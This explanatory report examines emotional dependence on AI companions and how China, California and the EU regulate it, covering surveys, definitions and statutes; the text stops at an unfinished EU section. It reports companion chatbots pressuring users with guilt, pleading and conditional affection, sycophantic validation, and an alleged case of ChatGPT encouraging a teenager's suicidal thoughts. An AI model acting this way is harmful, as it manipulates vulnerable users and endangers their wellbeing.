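# Emotional dependence on AI companions as a category for regulation

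## What are AI companions, and what does emotional dependence on one mean?

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for a continuing personal relationship, such as friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika, launched in 2017, gives each user a customisable friend or partner. Character.AI offers a huge catalogue of characters, many of them written by users, and Xingye, from the Shanghai company MiniMax, is a similar app for Chinese users. Since 2025, China and several US states have adopted rules that aim, among other things, to keep such chatbots from making people emotionally dependent on them. This is an unusual target for a law because the standard psychiatric manuals list no such disorder, researchers use the word "dependence" in several incompatible senses, and many people who take comfort from a chatbot are not obviously harmed.

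### How a chatbot comes to feel like a relationship

The first chatbot, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966), matched the user's words against patterns and returned scripted replies, which made its limits easy to spot. Today's companions run on large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. The provider (the business that offers the chatbot, usually called the "operator" in US statutes) typically places a description of a character's name, temperament, way of speaking and relation to the user before the conversation. Technically, a persona is just the model continuing the text in keeping with that description. Persistent memory works similarly. The app stores facts or summaries from earlier conversations and adds the relevant ones to the next, so that the companion can ask on Tuesday how Monday's job interview went.

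People who know they are talking to software can still feel that they have a relationship with it. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had identified as probably written by teenagers. They attribute the feeling to a combination of replies that fit what the user has just written, memory that gives the exchange a past, and a stable name, voice and set of apparent preferences that suggest someone is there. A character in a novel has a personality but cannot reply to the reader, and the early chatbot ELIZA could reply but had no shared past with its users.

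The best evidence for this account is what people did when one of the features broke. Users retyped facts that a character had forgotten and copied old conversations into new accounts, and one described a character as dead after a model update. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot was not real. These posts show that such experiences happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people with strong feelings are the most likely to post about them and nobody verified the writers' ages.

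Constant availability probably matters as much as any of this. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) summarises attachment theory as saying that people form attachments when they perceive a partner as safe and reliable, and a companion answers at any hour for little or no money. It also tends to agree with the user, a tendency usually called sycophancy. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a bill on children and chatbots, traces this to the stage of training that uses human feedback, which can reward replies that confirm what the user already thinks. One of the Reddit users wrote that a chatbot supplied most of what they wanted and that real people now had trouble matching it.

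General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can have these features too. They write in the first person, and many can recall earlier chats and flatter their users. According to the committee's analysis, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has advertised ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend". In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and at first removed the older GPT-4o from the standard menu. People who had grown attached to GPT-4o's personality were among those who protested, and the company restored it for paying customers. One user in the Reddit study compared an update to an unwanted breakup.

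Definitions of AI companions differ in which systems they cover. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), in *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, written for the European Parliament's research service, count chatbots designed for personalised, emotionally engaging interaction. California's 2025 statute, SB 243, covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, with exceptions for systems such as customer-service bots and video game characters. The committee's analysts read this definition as covering ChatGPT and Gemini. China's rules cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction", which could describe a general-purpose chatbot in one conversation and not in the next. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, find the text ambiguous about whether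 it covers such chatbots.

### How many people use them

The statistics are ambiguous in the same way. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots. The detailed results, in Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), show that 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Seeking support is more common among the young, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

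An Elon University survey three months later put the figure at 27% of online adults, mostly because it used a broader definition. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) counts anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves, which two-thirds of the group had done. Only a fifth of the group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat. A fifth of 27% is about 5% of online adults, close to Pew's 4% for companionship, so the two surveys' results are much closer than their headline figures. The Elon figures also show that companionship happens more on ChatGPT, which 83% of these users had used in the past six months, than on Character.AI, which 8% had used.

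Estimates of use also depend on the question asked. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of 1,000 adults had tried an "AI companion app" and that 8% called themselves frequent users, but the wording left respondents to decide what counts as one. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* describes a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those dating, engaged or married said they regularly interact with a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. Because the survey covered only young adults, this figure should not be generalized to all adults.

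The most quoted figure for American teenagers comes from a 2025 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media. It found that 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion, 52% did so at least a few times a month and 13% did so daily, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. But the survey used the word "companion" very loosely. Respondents were told that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion counted, and were given chatting about one's day or interests as an example, according to Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). The 72% is higher than the share of teenagers who had used a chatbot of any kind in a Pew survey, which was 64%, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*. Pew's figures for particular uses are safer. In autumn 2025, 16% of teenagers had used chatbots for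 casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026).

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 37% of those who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of this group sometimes feel it understands them better than most people do. A fifth of the children who use AI said a month without it would be hard, but the question covered all uses, including homework help, so it doesn't measure emotional dependence specifically.

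*New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in China. Over 60% had used AI, and more than 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how those children spend their time, though officials understandably noticed the result.

### Attachment, reliance, dependence, addiction, manipulation

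Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness and comfort from another. It is not harmful in itself, and it need not replace relationships with other people. In the Elon survey, 31% of companion users called their chatbot a friend, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it. Yet 59% would rather talk with friends and family, and 11% would rather talk with AI.

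Reliance describes what people do, whether or not they feel a bond with the AI. Someone who goes over a bad day with a chatbot every evening relies on it, much as other people rely on a long walk or a call to a sister. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional reliance as the extent to which a person turns to an AI for emotional support, and treats it as unproblematic until it becomes compulsive, exclusive or destructive of the person's autonomy. Nguyen, Li and colleagues considered drawing the line by intensity but rejected the idea because somebody would then have to decide how much comfort is too much. Over-reliance is easier to define in research on decision aids, where it means accepting an output that was wrong, because comfort can't be checked for correctness in the same way.

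Emotional dependence on an AI companion means relying on it for emotional needs, finding it hard to cut down, and suffering harm in other parts of life as a result. Laws rarely define it this fully. The definition includes harm because it would otherwise cover most close friendships. It also requires difficulty cutting down, so that it doesn't cover every hobby that lowers a student's grades.

Researchers disagree about which signs count. Nguyen and colleagues searched 114 conversations that users of Replika and Character.AI had donated for 14 behaviours relevant to overreliance, and found at least one in 63% of them. The two commonest were sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion. Users wrote that they had no need to talk to others only five times, and a compulsive return to the chatbot turned up once. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which set out rules for classifying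 ordinary chatbot conversations, takes the opposite view of private disclosure: however deep or vulnerable it is, it does not by itself amount even to mild attachment. The same confession about a failing marriage is therefore a risk indicator under one scheme and nothing at all under the other. (Nguyen and colleagues do stress that no single behaviour establishes dependence, and they found signs of actual harm in only about a tenth of the conversations.)

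Problematic use, a term from questionnaires modelled on addiction research, means use that a person has lost control of and continues despite harm. It requires no emotional bond. Addiction is a stronger claim. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, alters their mood, must increase to have the same effect, causes bad feelings when it stops, conflicts with the rest of life, and returns after attempts to quit. The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, ICD-11, defines gaming disorder by a shorter list: impaired control, growing priority over other activities, and continuation despite negative consequences, typically over twelve months.

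Vasiliu (2026) notes in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* that neither ICD-11 nor its American counterpart, DSM-5-TR, includes a chatbot disorder, and warns against treating ordinary behaviour as illness. Vasiliu arranges the terms as a pyramid, with problematic use at the base, dependence above it and addiction at the top. The definitions don't fit this order well. Problematic use involves impairment or distress, whereas dependence is a felt need that may involve neither loss of control nor clear impairment, so it is hard to see why dependence is more severe.

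Researchers have no settled definition of "dependence" that legislators could use in a statute. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" used interchangeably, sometimes without a definition. One 2025 paper called AI dependency a recognised form of behavioural addiction, while another from the same year said that dependence generally falls short of addiction. The review sorts the studies into work on compulsive use, emotional dependence, and cognitive reliance, which means handing one's thinking over to AI. A student who cannot begin an essay without ChatGPT shows cognitive reliance, which may have nothing to do with affection.

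Emotional manipulation is the use of guilt, pleading, flattery or similar pressure to change what a user does. Unlike emotional dependence, it describes the system's conduct rather than the user's state. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), participants described companions that said they needed the user, made affection conditional on the user's investment and pressed for more engagement. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Such pressure may not work, and a person may become dependent on a companion that never applies any.

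### Three cases

A widower who talks to an AI companion every night and sees his friends at weekends is attached to it and relies on it, but he is not dependent on it if nothing else in his life has suffered. He might well grieve if the company closed the app, as users of a companion app called Soulmate did when it shut down. The Beijing Review article describes a similar person, Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun who has spoken to her smart speaker every day for two years and feels more at ease for having it. Even if the widower would struggle to give the companion up, that seems insufficient to make him dependent, since most people would struggle to give up anyone they talk to every night.

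A fifteen-year-old stops seeing her friends and spends her evenings with a Character.AI character. The harm is visible, and one post in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues describes a similar case, with near-daily use at the expense of sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. We don't know whether she would find it hard to cut down, because she has not tried and may not want to. By the ICD-11 criteria for gaming disorder, she gives the activity increasing priority, but impaired control is unproven. It is also unclear whether her use of the chatbot caused her isolation, since her friendships may have soured first. Common Sense Media found that lonelier children use AI more, but says that loneliness could be driving the use or the use could be displacing healthier ways of coping. Most people would still call her dependent, and lawmakers probably have cases like hers in mind.

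Suppose a man wants to stop using his AI companion and cannot. He deletes the app, holds out for a week and reinstalls it. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) documents this cycle among teenagers on Character.AI, some of whom went through it several times. The man has lost control of his use, which makes it problematic if it is also harming him, and perhaps something like an addiction if it lasts. But it may not be *emotional* dependence. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries about chatbot addiction and distinguished between people caught up in roleplay, in endless questioning and in a relationship. A man who cannot stop extending a fantasy plot may feel little for its characters. A law about emotional dependence would then fit his case poorly, even though he is asking for help.

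Each case may or may not involve manipulation. A companion that pleads with the widower not to log off is manipulating him, even though he is fine. The girl's AI character may never have pleaded with her.

### How the matter reached lawmakers, and what a rule can attach to

Two deaths in the United States did the most to bring the subject to legislators' attention. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. His mother alleges that he had become deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrawn from life offline. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in California in April 2025. The complaint over his death alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from asking his family for help. Raine was using a general-purpose chatbot, which is one reason the definitions above matter.

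California enacted SB 243 in October 2025. No death in China had drawn comparable publicity, and policy discussions there often cited the Character.AI case, according to Singer and Sheehan. In September 2025, an influential Chinese standards body listed addiction to and dependence on humanlike AI among its recognised risks. A draft regulation followed at the end of the year, and the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The European Union still had no law specific to companions in May 2026, according to Negreiro and Anaç.

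A rule against dependence has to attach to something, and there are four candidates.

- The user's condition. Under China's rules, a provider must display a noticeable alert when a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addictive behaviour. Someone has to reach a judgement about a particular person.
- The likely effect of a design. California's SB 1119, in the version that legislators had before them in June 2026, defines a chatbot's replies to children as "excessively sycophantic" when they validate the user to an extent likely to impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Nobody need have become dependent; the question is what the product tends to do.
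- A list of forbidden behaviours. The same bill would require operators to prevent a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks, claiming to be conscious or soliciting gifts. An inspector could look for these in transcripts.
- The steps a provider must take. SB 243 requires operators to publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Compliance is a matter of whether the provider did these things, whatever became of the user.

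Real laws mix rules about behaviour with rules about effects. China's rules include a ban on obstructing a user who wants to leave and a required reminder after two hours of continuous use. California's ban on excessive sycophancy appears in a list of forbidden behaviours but defines sycophancy partly by its likely effect, so an inspector could not tell from a transcript alone whether a companion had broken it.

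The choice makes a practical difference to the three people above. A two-hour reminder reaches both the widower and the fifteen-year-old if they talk for long enough, and nobody has to decide which of them is dependent. An alert for excessive dependence should reach the fifteen-year-old but not the widower, if the company can tell them apart from their conversations. A ban on pleading protects anyone whose companion pleads with them to stay, but it doesn't help the man who keeps reinstalling his app, because the app has never done that.

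## How does China regulate dependence on humanlike AI?

China's rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Humanlike Interactive AI Services. Five agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They are an agency order, not a law passed by the national legislature. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) contains a Japanese translation of all 32 articles.

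The state news agency Xinhua (2026) described the rules as aimed at curbing emotional dependency on companion bots. Providers may not induce dependence or make it a goal of their service, and they must be able to warn of it and show a notice to users who seem excessively dependent. But the Measures never define dependence. A December 2025 draft would have required companies to assess how dependent each user was, but the agencies dropped that duty from the final text.

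Earlier Chinese regulation of AI dealt first with data and algorithms and then with content, as the legal scholar Chen Zihan recounts in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (Legal Daily, 2026). A regulator can delete or label a single faked video, but Chen argues that a conversation can manipulate the user even when every message in it is acceptable, so the regulator has to look at how the product interacts with people over time.

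### Which services the Measures cover

The Measures apply to AI services offered to the public in China that simulate a person's personality, ways of thinking and style of communication to provide "continuing emotional interaction" (持续性的情感互动). They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, study tools and scientific research only if these involve no such interaction.

The final Measures added the word "continuing". The draft covered any "emotional interaction". In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, Jia and Long (2026) thought that phrase might need clarifying. Singer and Sheehan's doubts about general-purpose chatbots also concerned the draft. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), also at Han Kun, treat continuity as the deciding test in the final version, which they read as covering long-term companionship but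 not a one-off exchange with a customer-service bot. But the Measures set no minimum number of conversations or weeks, so general-purpose chatbots remain a borderline case.

It is also unclear whether the Measures cover foreign apps. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a client briefing, points out that China's 2023 rules on generative AI expressly apply to foreign providers and that the new Measures don't mention them. The firm concludes that offshore services are probably exempt. Jia and Long read nearly the same words in the draft as covering services offered from abroad.

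### The bans on inducing dependence

Article 8 prohibits seven kinds of activity, one of which directly concerns dependence: "excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, damaging users' real relationships" (roughly translated from the Chinese quoted in Guo (2026), *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*). Excessive catering (过度迎合) is close to what English-language researchers call sycophancy.

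The clause has no "and" or "or" between its main parts, so it can be read as a chain or as a list. City-Yuwa's translation makes it a chain, in which the provider flatters the user too much, thereby induces dependence, and damages the user's relationships. The Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) paraphrases it with the punctuation of an ordinary list, as if each part were a separate offence. If the chain reading is right, a companion that makes someone dependent without damaging their relationships does not break the rule. The official punctuation seems to favour this reading, because it has a stronger break before the words about relationships. The purpose that Duan and colleagues attribute to the ban also seems to favour it. They say that an endlessly patient and positive companion may change what people expect of each other and weaken their ability to get along.

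A separate prohibition covers emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their rights or interests. Duan and colleagues give improper sales pressure and investment advice as examples. A companion that pleads with its user to stay and chat might fall outside this prohibition, since it's not obvious that staying another ten minutes is an unreasonable decision or harms anyone's legal interests.

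Article 10 bars providers from making it a "service goal" to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. The draft said "design goal", and the agencies also replaced "design" with "deployment" in the neighbouring sentence about when safety measures must be in place. The new wording may better cover a company that designs a harmless product and later runs it to maximise the time people spend on it. But few companies write down that they want addicted users, and a target such as more minutes per user per day is not clearly the same as a goal of inducing addiction.

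Together, these bans go further than the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published for comment on 27 December 2025. The draft would have prohibited "emotional traps" that lead to bad decisions and services that damage relationships, but it would have prohibited inducing dependence only when that was a design goal.

### What happened to the duty to assess dependence

Draft Article 11 required every provider to be able to recognise a user's state. The provider had to assess the user's emotions and "degree of dependence" (依赖程度) on the product while protecting privacy, and intervene if it found extreme emotions or addiction.

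That duty did not survive. Article 13 of the final Measures requires providers to identify the "safety risks" that users face and then describes two situations. When a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must generate calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. When a user faces a serious financial loss or is clearly in danger of suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in with help and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The article does not mention dependence. The agencies changed much else at the same time:

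| Matter | Draft, December 2025 | Final Measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inducing dependence | Ban on having it as a design goal | Ban on having it as a service goal, and on the conduct itself |
| Watching users | Assess emotions and degree of dependence | Identify safety risks |
| Risk of suicide | A human takes over the conversation; the company calls a contact | The company intervenes and calls a contact |
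| Notice that replies are AI-generated | At first use, at each new login and on signs of excessive dependence | On signs of excessive dependence, besides a general duty to disclose AI |
| Long sessions | After two hours, advice to pause | Every two hours, advice to watch the time |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other services under 14 |
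| Older people | No simulation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The agencies may have dropped the assessment to protect privacy, since a company would have to analyse its users' most intimate conversations to grade each user's dependence. They may also have concluded that nobody knew how to grade it.

Two duties concerning dependent users remain. Article 10 requires providers to be able to warn of the risk of "excessive dependence" (过度依赖), where the draft had only "dependence". Under Article 18, a provider that finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction must remind the user, with a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that an AI service is generating the replies.

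This reminder is a rather weak remedy. It does not have to mention dependence, suggest a break or offer help. Someone who deletes and reinstalls a companion app every week already knows it is software. Duan and colleagues say that people who clearly know they are talking to a machine are much less likely to become dependent, but they cite no evidence. In the Reddit study by Namvarpour and colleagues, some teenagers had strong feelings for chatbots they knew were not real.

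The draft required companies to look for signs of dependence. Under the final text, a company that never looks will "discover" fewer signs and so have to show fewer notices. A regulator could still argue that a company with no means of noticing dependent users lacks the warning ability that Article 10 requires. Neither article specifies what companies should look for.

The two-hour reminder, by contrast, goes to everyone who has used the service continuously for two hours, repeats after each further two hours, and concerns only the length of use. Latham & Watkins' summary lists it among a provider's duties to users who show signs of dependence, which would make it far narrower, but City-Yuwa's full text puts it in a separate sentence without that condition. Xinhua describes the rules as requiring platforms to limit excessive use, but an adult who gets the reminder can dismiss it and keep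 using the service.

### Whether any Chinese text defines dependence

Neither the Measures nor the draft defines dependence, excessive dependence or addiction, or lists signs of them. The draft's definitions article defined only "provider". Explanations in state media are no more specific. In People's Daily Overseas Edition's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026), Zheng Qinghua, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said that the Measures establish a system for recognising users' states, reminding them of the time and intervening in crises. The article does not describe a dependent user's state. Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Guo on the day the rules took effect that supporting standards still had to be developed.

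A technical standard could in principle supply what the Measures lack, but Ma Yufei, a legal scholar at Renmin University, explains in the Legal Daily's *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* (2026) that there is no accepted way to measure excessive catering. A company can count hours of use, exchanges per day, the proportion of emotional words or the share of use that happens at night, but these are only indirect indicators. Ma is writing about the system's flattery, not the user's dependence, though the same indicators are the obvious candidates for measuring dependence and have the same weakness. A nurse who chats at three in the morning, for example, would score badly on night-time use because of her shifts rather than her feelings.

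According to Ma, standards therefore rely on procedural requirements, such as night-time restrictions and reminders about time. They also have weak legal force. The only mandatory national standard that applies to these services, GB 45438-2025, covers the labelling of AI-generated content. The others are mostly voluntary standards from industry associations, and courts usually treat a standard as a guide to how careful a company should have been rather than as a legal duty.

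Ma prefers grading products to grading users. A service would carry heavier duties the stronger its persona, the more it caters to emotions, the more its design encourages people to stay, and the more persistent the interaction. Companies would not have to diagnose users, but someone would first have to find a way to measure how strongly a service caters to emotions.

### Minors and older people

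Article 14 bans providers from offering minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or similar intimate relationships, even if their parents agree. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other humanlike service. Providers must take effective steps to identify minors, generally switch them to a "minor mode", and offer a way to complain about the decision. This mode must include time limits and reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive risk alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

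The ban on virtual partners applies regardless of how the child is coping. A fifteen-year-old may not have an AI boyfriend even if she talks to him for only ten minutes a week. The Measures presumably allow her to have an AI friend, on whom she could become just as dependent, although they do not specify whether a close friendship counts as intimate.

Newspapers have used large surveys to justify the attention to children. In *给AI的“人情味”划条红线*, a commentary for Zhejiang Daily, Dong Bihui (2026) cites a Wenzhou hospital's study of more than 40,000 schoolchildren, which found that excessive use of AI disrupted normal life for about 13% of adolescents. That figure covers AI use in general, including for homework. Dong also clarifies the much-cited finding that a fifth of Chinese pupils want to talk only to AI. The pupils were describing what they want when something is troubling them.

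For older people the agencies went the other way. The draft would have barred companies from simulating an older user's relatives, so a widow of 78 could not have had an AI version of her late husband. The final Measures contain no such ban. They encourage the use of humanlike AI to keep older people company, and Article 15 requires providers to guide them towards healthy use, warn them prominently of risks and answer their requests for help. (Duan and colleagues describe a separate draft on digital humans that would restrict the use of dead people's likenesses.)

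### Leaving a companion, and losing one

Article 19 requires providers to give users an easy way to leave. When a user asks to leave, whether by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the user by keeping the interaction going. The draft applied this only to emotional companionship services, but the final text applies it to everything the Measures cover. It is the easiest of the rules on manipulation to check, since an inspector can ask a companion to end the conversation and see whether it does.

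China's rules do not clearly cover a guilt-inducing message sent the morning after a user leaves. The legal scholar Cui Jingzi, in the Legal Daily's *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026), calls for more detailed rules that would bar companies from using emotional pressure to make leaving harder and give users separate controls over the features that strengthen the bond. Such controls could let someone keep a companion but make it less intense.

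The Measures do much less for people whose companion disappears. Under Article 20, a provider that ends its service must tell users in advance or, if it can't, publish a notice promptly. There is no minimum notice period and no duty to help distressed users. The draft had also covered technical failures and the removal of individual features. The final article apparently doesn't require a company to tell users when it replaces the model behind a character, which some users experience as the character's death.

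### Safety assessments and penalties

A provider must carry out a safety assessment and report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a humanlike service or adds humanlike features, when new technology substantially changes the service, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Risks to national security or the public interest also require an assessment. The regulator reviews the reports every year and can inspect a company on site. App stores must check that an app has completed its assessment and filings, and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

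Article 23 requires the assessment to concentrate on a list of topics that includes the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service, how the company handles users in extreme situations, and protections for minors and older people. The list does not mention dependence. The draft would have required companies to assess their compliance with its Articles 8 to 20, including the one on the degree of dependence, so this is a second place where the subject was removed. A company might still discuss dependence under the heading of safety measures, and regulators can add topics.

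Ethics review may cover some of what the assessment misses. Article 9 requires providers to have an ethics review system, and separate rules from April 2026 require outside experts to review certain high-risk projects. These include the development of "human–machine integration systems" that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health. Duan and colleagues think companion robots could fall into this category.

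If another law already sets a penalty, that penalty applies. Otherwise the authorities can issue a warning or public criticism, order the company to correct the problem and make it suspend new registrations. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, which Latham & Watkins put at about $1,500 to $15,000. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm. These sums are trivial for a large company, and the power to close a service or keep it out of app stores is a much more serious threat.

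### Changes by companies, and criticism

The Measures' first visible effect was on registration. When People's Daily Overseas Edition tried several apps in August 2026, it found that EVE and MoMood, among others, had made identity checks compulsory. Users who claimed to be adults had to enter a name, an identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. The contact requirement follows from Article 12, which applies it to all users, whereas the draft had applied it only to minors and older people. Several platforms had also tightened their minor modes. Although the Measures don't require a curfew, some platforms locked minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., much as China restricts children's gaming hours.

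All of this concerns who may use the apps and when, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the companions have become less ingratiating. Yao Rong, a professor of education at East China Normal University, told the newspaper that pop-ups and a mode for minors do not prove that a platform has done its duty. Yao would also ask whether the design entices people to keep talking and deepens their dependence, and whether the company acts effectively once it finds a risk. Ma's article of 26 November, published four months after the rules took effect, discusses how to apply them but cites no penalties. There may have been some, but the article gives companies no example of what counts as inducing dependence.

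Academic critics mostly want the Measures to be more precise. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) object that the central concepts are loosely defined, that it is unclear which businesses in the supply chain carry the duties, and that the criteria for vulnerable users are too crude. They propose considering users' mental state and testing products for risk in advance. Considering mental state makes sense, since a lonely 40-year-old may be in more danger than a cheerful 70-year-old. But doing so would also bring back much of the assessment of individual users that the agencies had just removed.

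Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, sees a difference of philosophy between China and the United States. In this account, American laws leave the relationship to the user's choice and intervene mainly in emergencies such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and actively protects their real relationships. Xin was comparing American laws with the Chinese draft, and the contrast is less sharp with the final Measures. The bans in Articles 8 and 10 still reflect a concern for real relationships, but the final Measures drop the assessment of dependence, so companies' duties to an individual adult are largely limited to notices and crisis procedures.

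In July, Fan called for more detailed supervision and for supporting standards, and encouraged companies to test their products in a state-backed "sandbox", a controlled environment for trying out new systems. That statement is the closest thing to an official answer to the demand for precision. In late November, Ma was still calling for an integrated standard for humanlike services, with mandatory definitions and test methods.

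## How does the European Union address dependence?

No EU law in force makes it an offence to cause emotional dependence on a chatbot. Negreiro and Anaç list three general laws that may apply to AI companions: the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (which governs online platforms) and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In autumn 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed two laws that would come much closer to doing so. The EU KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September, would restrict chatbot designs "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would cover addictive features more generally, including for adults. Neither can take effect until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text.

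### What the AI Act already forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans a short list of practices. Two of the bans could cover AI companions.

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions hold. The technique must materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. And this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

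Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behaviour. This ban also requires that the distortion cause significant harm or be likely to. Both bans apply whether the distortion is the objective or only the effect, so a regulator does not have to prove that the company intended it.

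The harm threshold largely determines whether the prohibition covers emotional dependence. A recital (an explanatory paragraph that precedes an EU law's articles) mentions harm to psychological health as well as physical and financial harm, and includes harms that build up over time. That suits dependence, which rarely results from a single message. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices go further, giving the example of a companion app that imitates human emotion to the point that users become emotionally dependent and behave as if addicted. The guidelines link this to harms as serious as suicidal behaviour. They are not binding, and the example is extreme. It treats dependence as a route to significant harm, which leaves open whether dependence alone would meet the threshold.

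If a widower's nightly AI companion pleads with him to stay and he stays another half hour, the lost sleep is not significant harm. A fifteen-year-old who has stopped seeing her friends has a much stronger case, because her age counts as a vulnerability and months of isolation could be significant harm. A regulator would still have to show that the system exploited her age and that this changed her behaviour. Article 5(1)(a) does not protect a man who keeps reinstalling an app that never manipulated him.

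The list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness. A lonely adult of 40, neither disabled nor poor, might qualify through a "specific social situation", but the recital's examples are people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities, which suggests that the legislators were not thinking of loneliness.

In *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for the AI Act to explicitly acknowledge the psychological damage of dependency and emotional manipulation, without requiring physical harm. The Act does not currently require physical harm. An explicit mention would still be useful to a regulator deciding whether to open a case, who now has to argue from a recital and a non-binding example, but it would not make causation easier to prove.

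A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine under China's Measures is much lower, at 200,000 yuan.

### Disclosure, and the fine against Replika

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is already obvious. Providers must disclose this by the first interaction but need not repeat it, which makes disclosure an even weaker remedy for dependence than China's reminder.

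The best-known European action against an AI companion relied on data protection law. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The regulator was worried about children and emotionally fragile people, and noted that an app that acts on a user's mood could increase the risks to them. That is close to a concern about dependence, but the Garante had to base its case on the GDPR, which regulates the handling of personal data.

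In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no effective age check despite claiming to exclude minors. None of these violations concerned emotional dependence. A company could have corrected all three without changing the companion's personality or the messages it sent to Italian adults.

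The Digital Services Act requires platforms to protect minors, but it was designed for services that carry other people's content, and a chatbot generates its own. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) describes standalone chatbots as being in a regulatory grey zone under the Act. The Act is easier to apply to a companion inside a social network than to the same companion in its own app.

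### From Parliament's resolution to the KIDS Act

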